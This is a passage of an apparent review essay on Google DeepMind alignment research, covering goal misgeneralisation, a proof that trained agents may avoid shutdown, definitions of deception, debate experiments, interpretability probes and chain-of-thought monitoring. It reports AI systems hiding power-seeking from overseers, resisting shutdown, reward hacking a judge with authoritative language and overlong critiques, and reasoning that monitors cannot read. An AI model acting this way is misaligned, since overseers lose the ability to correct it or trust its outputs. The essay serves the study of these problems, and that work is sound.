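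An agent that is good only at goals it must achieve with its next action doesn't have to contain such a model. This exception doesn't settle what a MONA agent knows, because its overseer approves actions for their long-term value.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

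All these results concern information that someone could extract from an agent's choices. They don't show that the agent plans with a world model. The extraction method also needs a list of the environment's states, which nobody has for a language model working on the internet. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem in arguing for language models that simulate an agent's environment. The theorem supports the value of world knowledge but not the need for a separate simulator, because it implies that a sufficiently capable agent already has the information.

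An agent also has to interpret its own actions correctly. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega and colleagues describe how a model trained to predict sequences can delude itself. Suppose it learns from experts who know which of two doors hides a prize. The model doesn't know, so it picks a door at random. If it picks the left door, it interprets that choice as if an expert had made it and concludes that the prize is on the left. To avoid this error, the model should treat its past actions as interventions, which give no evidence about facts it didn't know. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) had already presented an adaptive agent that uses this rule.

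### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Knowing how the world works doesn't give an agent the right goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and lost reward for mistakes. The order varied, but during training an expert bot often visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its past rewards.

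The reward was correct and depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres, although a separate signal trained the agent to predict the bot's position. In training, following the bot led to much the same behaviour as finding the right spheres. In specification gaming, by contrast, the feedback favours the wrong behaviour, as the CoastRunners score did.

The agent was still competent, since it moved skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary failure to generalise. Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only when a system could still do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits a different task. They don't require the system to represent a goal internally.

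Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including the CoinRun agent, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They originally called the problem "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the DeepMind team's term. Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values it had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

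More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But designers have to know what to vary, and many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with another method learned the right goal without any reward information from the changed levels, though it kept learning in those levels. Making the agent more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a better model of its environment may just pursue the wrong goal more effectively. *Your Policy Regulariser is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), another post on the blog, describes a different kind of robustness. Penalising a policy for departing from a default is equivalent to training it against an imaginary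 opponent who can alter the rewards within limits.

The blog's *What mechanisms drive agent behaviour?* (2021) describes experiments that can reveal which goal an agent has learned. In one, whether the floor is grass or sand usually indicates which end of a corridor holds a reward. An agent that follows the floor and one that looks for the reward behave alike until the experimenter changes the floor and leaves the reward where it is. To design this test, the experimenter must already suspect that the agent might be following the floor.

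It is unclear how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice. Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of their examples to produce it. In their possible case from a deployed model, InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting, but the cause may instead be that raters preferred helpful answers to harmless ones.

### From a wrong goal to seeking power

In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), Kenton, Shah and colleagues reviewed published accounts of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. They sorted the accounts by technical cause and by the path to disaster, then set out a threat model that members of DeepMind's safety team broadly agreed on. Like the team's 2023 slides, it combines specification gaming with goal misgeneralisation. In this scenario, developers fine-tune a large pretrained model using human feedback, some of which is wrong, while the rest fits more than one goal. The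 system plans towards an unintended goal, seeks power because power helps with most goals, and hides this from people who could stop it.

The two causes can certainly occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also notes. Hiding is hard to detect during training because, as Shah and colleagues observed, a well-informed deceptive model would then behave exactly like the intended one. The weaker step is from an unintended goal to seeking power. In 2023, Krakovna and János Kramár tried to support it with a proof in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. In simplified form, the argument has these premises:

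1. The agent learns a goal, in the form of a reward for each state, that agrees with the rewards it received in training.
2. Many goals do so, because training puts no constraint on states that the agent never encountered. The agent is equally likely to have learned any of them.
3. In a new situation, the agent can accept shutdown and stay in that state, or avoid it and settle in any of $n$ other states. Training constrained the reward for none of these $n+1$ states.
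4. The agent is far-sighted, so it chooses whichever final state has the highest reward.

If a goal makes shutdown the best option, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the $n$ other states gives a new goal that fits the training just as well but makes avoiding shutdown better. So, ignoring ties, only one goal in $n+1$ makes shutdown the best option. With nine other states, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 0.9.

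The counting is sound, so the conclusion depends on the premises. The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is probably false. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, but the researchers reported that the agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Networks favour some goals over others, and this bias could make avoiding shutdown more or less likely than the count implies.

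Developers can also train a model to accept shutdown, which rules out many of the goals that favour avoiding it. Whether the model would still accept shutdown in unfamiliar situations is another question about generalisation. The proof also doesn't cover agents that have a short horizon or lack a stable goal that carries over to new situations. Krakovna and Kramár show that an agent can resist shutdown without any special desire for survival, but they don't estimate how likely any real system is to do so.

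The threat model also depends on deception, which Ward and colleagues defined in causal terms in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the first agent does not believe. They infer belief from behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. A chatbot that repeats an error it believes is therefore not deceiving anyone. The definition is hard to apply when a claim makes no difference to what the agent does, because its behaviour then doesn't show whether it believes the claim.

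## Overseeing and interpreting language models

Two years earlier, *Alignment of Language Agents* had defined deception without mentioning belief or intention. A model deceives someone if that person responds in a way that would be appropriate if a false claim were true, and the response benefits the model. The benefit can be a higher reward in training. A white lie that pleases a rater is therefore deception, but an untrue statement that brings the model no benefit is an error. Developers decide what to reward, so they can try to remove the benefit, but they have no agreed way to find out what a model intends.

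Alignment researchers had mostly written about "delegate agents", which act on someone's behalf, often in the physical world. The 2021 paper dealt with language agents, which only produce text, and challenged the view that such systems could do little serious harm. It named four failures: deception, manipulation, harmful content and objective gaming. Its definition of manipulation covers bypassing someone's reasoning, inducing a faulty belief or emotion, and putting pressure on them. Even a frightening but accurate health warning could count. The paper accepts this breadth because developers would rather know about such behaviour than miss it. Objective gaming is specification gaming in text. In one case, researchers rewarded a negotiating agent for successful deals but didn't penalise it for departing from human language. It developed a way of negotiating that worked against earlier versions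 of itself but was unintelligible to people.

### Debate

Human feedback can correct these failures only if the people giving it notice them. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a form of amplified oversight meant to help them do so. Two models argue about an answer in a zero-sum game, and a weaker judge picks the winner.

The judge doesn't need to follow everything. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one call to a software library. The argument then narrows to which version of the library is installed, which a person can check without reading the rest of the code. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth,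 so rewarding models for winning could also teach them to deceive.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each, with two possible answers per question. In three reading tasks, the debaters saw an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and one task with images, the debaters and the judge had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength acted as judges.

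The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy, but this is a low bar. The more important comparison is with a judge who answers alone, and there the results were mixed:

- On the reading tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all of them did better still when they could read the article themselves.
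- On the text tasks with no hidden information, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage (p = 0.037) and gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no statistically significant one (p = 0.1). It made both the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro worse.
- On the image task, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

In another comparison, the arguing model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 88 percent of the reading questions, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of the image questions. In consultancy, the judge found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Compared with consultancy, debate made the judge somewhat less accurate when the model was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for training, since a judge who accepts wrong answers rewards the model for giving them.

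The judges may have been the weak point. In 11 of the 12 failures the researchers examined on a logic task, the strongest judge made a reasoning error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* gave the same diagnosis and described a plan to train better judges before training the debaters.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal from outside Google DeepMind, tested newer models. A model answered a programming or logic problem, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the model defended its own answer. In debate, a second copy of the model also gave an independent opinion. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

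| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

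The last two columns cover only cases where the judge reached the right verdict. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program broke when its input was zero, but the judge wrongly replied that the code handled zero as a special case. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest an easy check to make before relying on debate. Later rebuttals made almost no difference, so a single critique was about as useful as a full debate.

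Neither study trained the debaters, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary RLAIF, the model wrote solutions and earned reward when the judge accepted them. In debate, the same model also learned to write critiques, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

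With ordinary training, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed, and the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent with ordinary training, and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers.

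How long the two-point gain lasts matters more than its size, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge, since debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. A separate experiment gives some evidence that debate itself helps. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Letting the solver rebut the critique kept this judge accurate for longer than a critique alone did.

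Debate also created a new way to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think the players will generally exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their critic became adversarial even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because attacking them earned more reward.

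### What debate can prove

The original theory showed that a judge with limited computing power could settle very complex questions, but it assumed that the debaters' power was unlimited. Real models may be unable to find a refutation even when one exists. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves a more practical result, in which the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements however long the computation is. For a legal contract, a person might check only a few sentences, regardless of the contract's length.

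In exchange, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that could mean documenting how every part works and answering every plausible criticism in advance. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops related protocols in which a single model does the proving.

Recursive debate saves this work by expanding only the disputed parts, but a dishonest debater can exploit that. Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion by breaking it into 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob knows the argument is wrong, but when he picks a claim to challenge, it will be true 99 times out of 100. This problem, called obfuscated arguments, has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

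*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the mistake in an argument. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true, and Alice must choose an estimate that she thinks is too high or too low. If the argument has a hundred claims and Bob gives each one 99 percent, his estimates are fair given what both of them know, so Alice cannot exploit them. But they imply that one of the claims is probably false, which is enough to make the argument fail. The proof shows that Bob can find suitable estimates with computing effort comparable to Alice's, and so win on average against a dishonest opponent.

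The same example also shows a drawback of the method. If all 100 claims were true, each of Bob's estimates would be wrong by only one percentage point. That error might be too small for Alice to win on, so her correct argument could fail. She needs an argument that survives small changes in the probabilities, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. A programmer might meet it by providing many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true conclusion, the protocol rejects it. The protocol still rejects false conclusions, so instability makes the method less useful without making it less safe.

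The original main theorem used an incorrect definition of stability. A revision dated July 2026 corrects this by measuring changes in each claim's overall probability instead of its probability given other claims. The theorem is still about idealised players, and nobody yet knows how many real questions have stable arguments.

### Helping people check facts

The experiments above use language models as judges, but amplified oversight is ultimately meant to help people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind team studied people checking factual claims in AI output. Shah and Farquhar report that giving raters evidence found by an AI helped a lot, but that also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

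This suggests that more explanation doesn't always mean better oversight. A rater who sees only the evidence has to decide whether it supports the claim, but one who also sees a confident conclusion can accept it without checking, and is then least useful when the AI is wrong. The gpt-oss judge failed in a similar way when it stopped checking claims itself.

### Looking for knowledge inside a model

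Interpretability could help by revealing what a model knows without relying on what it says. One hope was to find an internal signal for truth without telling the search which statements were true. The researcher takes a yes-or-no question and writes one version answered "yes", $x^+$, and one answered "no", $x^-$. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, assigns each version a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises

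$$\big(p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1\big)^2+\min\big(p(x^+),p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term makes the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving both 0.5. The idea is that a model's knowledge should be consistent, so a signal that is consistent in this way may reflect what the model knows.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) shows that a low loss doesn't prove a probe has found knowledge. If half the questions end with the irrelevant word "banana" and the rest with "shed", a probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" after "banana", and do the reverse after "shed". The two numbers always add up to one and neither is ever close to 0.5, so the loss is zero, but the probe has learned only which word ended the question. A probe could do the same with any other yes-or-no property of the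 questions.

In the experiments, several search methods picked up prominent features other than truth, though a search might still find truth first in a real network that represents it prominently enough. The team had hoped for a stronger demonstration, in which a model had many truth-like features representing what different people believe. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the experiments fell short of that, probably because the model was too weak. The result is a good reason to reject consistency as a sufficient test, but it doesn't show that models lack a usable representation of truth.

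### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

In 2024 the team's interpretability work focused on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity $x$ as an approximate sum,

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction in the model's activity and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. If the remaining features correspond to recognisable concepts, a researcher can read off what the model is representing. The team designed two improved versions and released Gemma Scope, a large open set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models.

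In March 2025 the team reported testing whether this helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared classifiers built from the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the original activity. The important test was on kinds of prompt absent from the training data, where the linear probe did very well and the autoencoder-based classifiers did worse. Training autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

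One likely reason is that the sum above is only approximate. If the autoencoder fails to reconstruct some of the information about harmful intent, a classifier given only the autoencoder's features can't use that information. Harmful intent may also be spread over many features, so a classifier limited to a few of them will miss cases.

People who still support sparse autoencoders reasonably reply that a linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only concepts someone has already thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, and may be more useful for discovering unexpected concepts or faults in a dataset. The March test does not settle whether they are, because the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted to find.

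The team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders after largely negative results on several practical tasks. Shah and Farquhar call the new approach "pragmatic", meaning that researchers choose an important problem and measure whether looking inside the model helps. Probes now help protect Gemini against misuse. The team has also investigated suspicious behaviour case by case, and traced one apparent instance of self-preservation to ambiguous instructions. It has not dropped sparse autoencoders altogether, since Gemma Scope 2 includes them for the newer Gemma 3 models.

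Some earlier work had tried to explain particular mechanisms in more detail. A study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, explained much of how the model picks the right letter on a multiple-choice test once it has determined the answer. "Fact Finding" failed to explain how early layers retrieve facts, which was its main aim, but it ruled out some simple hypotheses. The team also studied grokking, where a network suddenly does well on new examples long after it has mastered its training data. The team's explanation, based on the efficiency of competing circuits, correctly predicted new phenomena, but the safety benefits the team had hoped for mostly didn't appear.

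### Consistent answers and readable reasoning

The team has also recently trained models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. A model may answer a question correctly, then change its answer when the user mentions a mistaken belief. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when someone rewords it. In consistency training, the researchers train the model to respond to the altered prompt as it did to the clean one. Alex Irpan, Alex Turner and colleagues compared this method with one that matches the model's internal activity across the two prompts. Both reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, but matching responses worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Because the training targets come from the model itself, developers don't need to keep rewriting example answers as the model improves. If the model's response to the clean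 prompt is wrong, though, this training teaches it to repeat the mistake.

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, though it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. According to Shah and Farquhar, the prevailing opinion a couple of years ago was that this made it effectively useless for monitoring. They reply that unfaithful reasoning tends to appear on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without writing out its reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before producing each word, so on a hard task it may need to write down intermediate results and build on them.

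The team calls this the necessity argument and reports experimental support for it. The argument is strongest for harmful plans that take a lot of reasoning, and weak for harmful acts that a model can choose with little thought. It is also weaker for systems that do more of their reasoning in internal states, since they have less need to write it down. With this concern in mind, the team has proposed a measure of how much hidden sequential computation a model can do, called opaque serial depth, and studied DiffusionGemma, a text-generating diffusion model.

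Even if the information has to be in the text, people may not be able to understand it. Models currently tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing, but further training can weaken that tendency. The risk is greatest when two rewards conflict. If a model is rewarded for an outcome that requires certain reasoning but penalised for writing that reasoning down, training favours reasoning that readers can't recognise. Rewarding clearer explanations doesn't create the same conflict. Developers therefore have to check what the rest of training encourages before they reward or penalise the reasoning itself. The team has also built evaluations for scheming, though Shah and Farquhar expect them to catch early and less competent cases, not very capable ones.

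### The recaps of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024 the team named three main bets: amplified oversight, interpretability and frontier safety, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities. All three were still active in July 2026, after the team had shifted towards work on Gemini. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which the earlier recap did not present as a priority, was now the first highlight. The work on debate had changed less. Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of the oversight team's effort went into debate experiments, which were unpublished at the time. The training study came out the following month and used a fixed judge, so the 2024 plan to improve the judges first remains at least partly untested.

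In the 2026 recap, Shah and Farquhar also say their impression is that the team's work helped persuade the field to preserve readable reasoning, and they believe its move away from sparse autoencoders significantly influenced interpretability researchers elsewhere. Both claims are plausible, but the recap offers little evidence for either. The main position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring had co-authors from several organisations, so it is hard to tell how much this team did to persuade the field.
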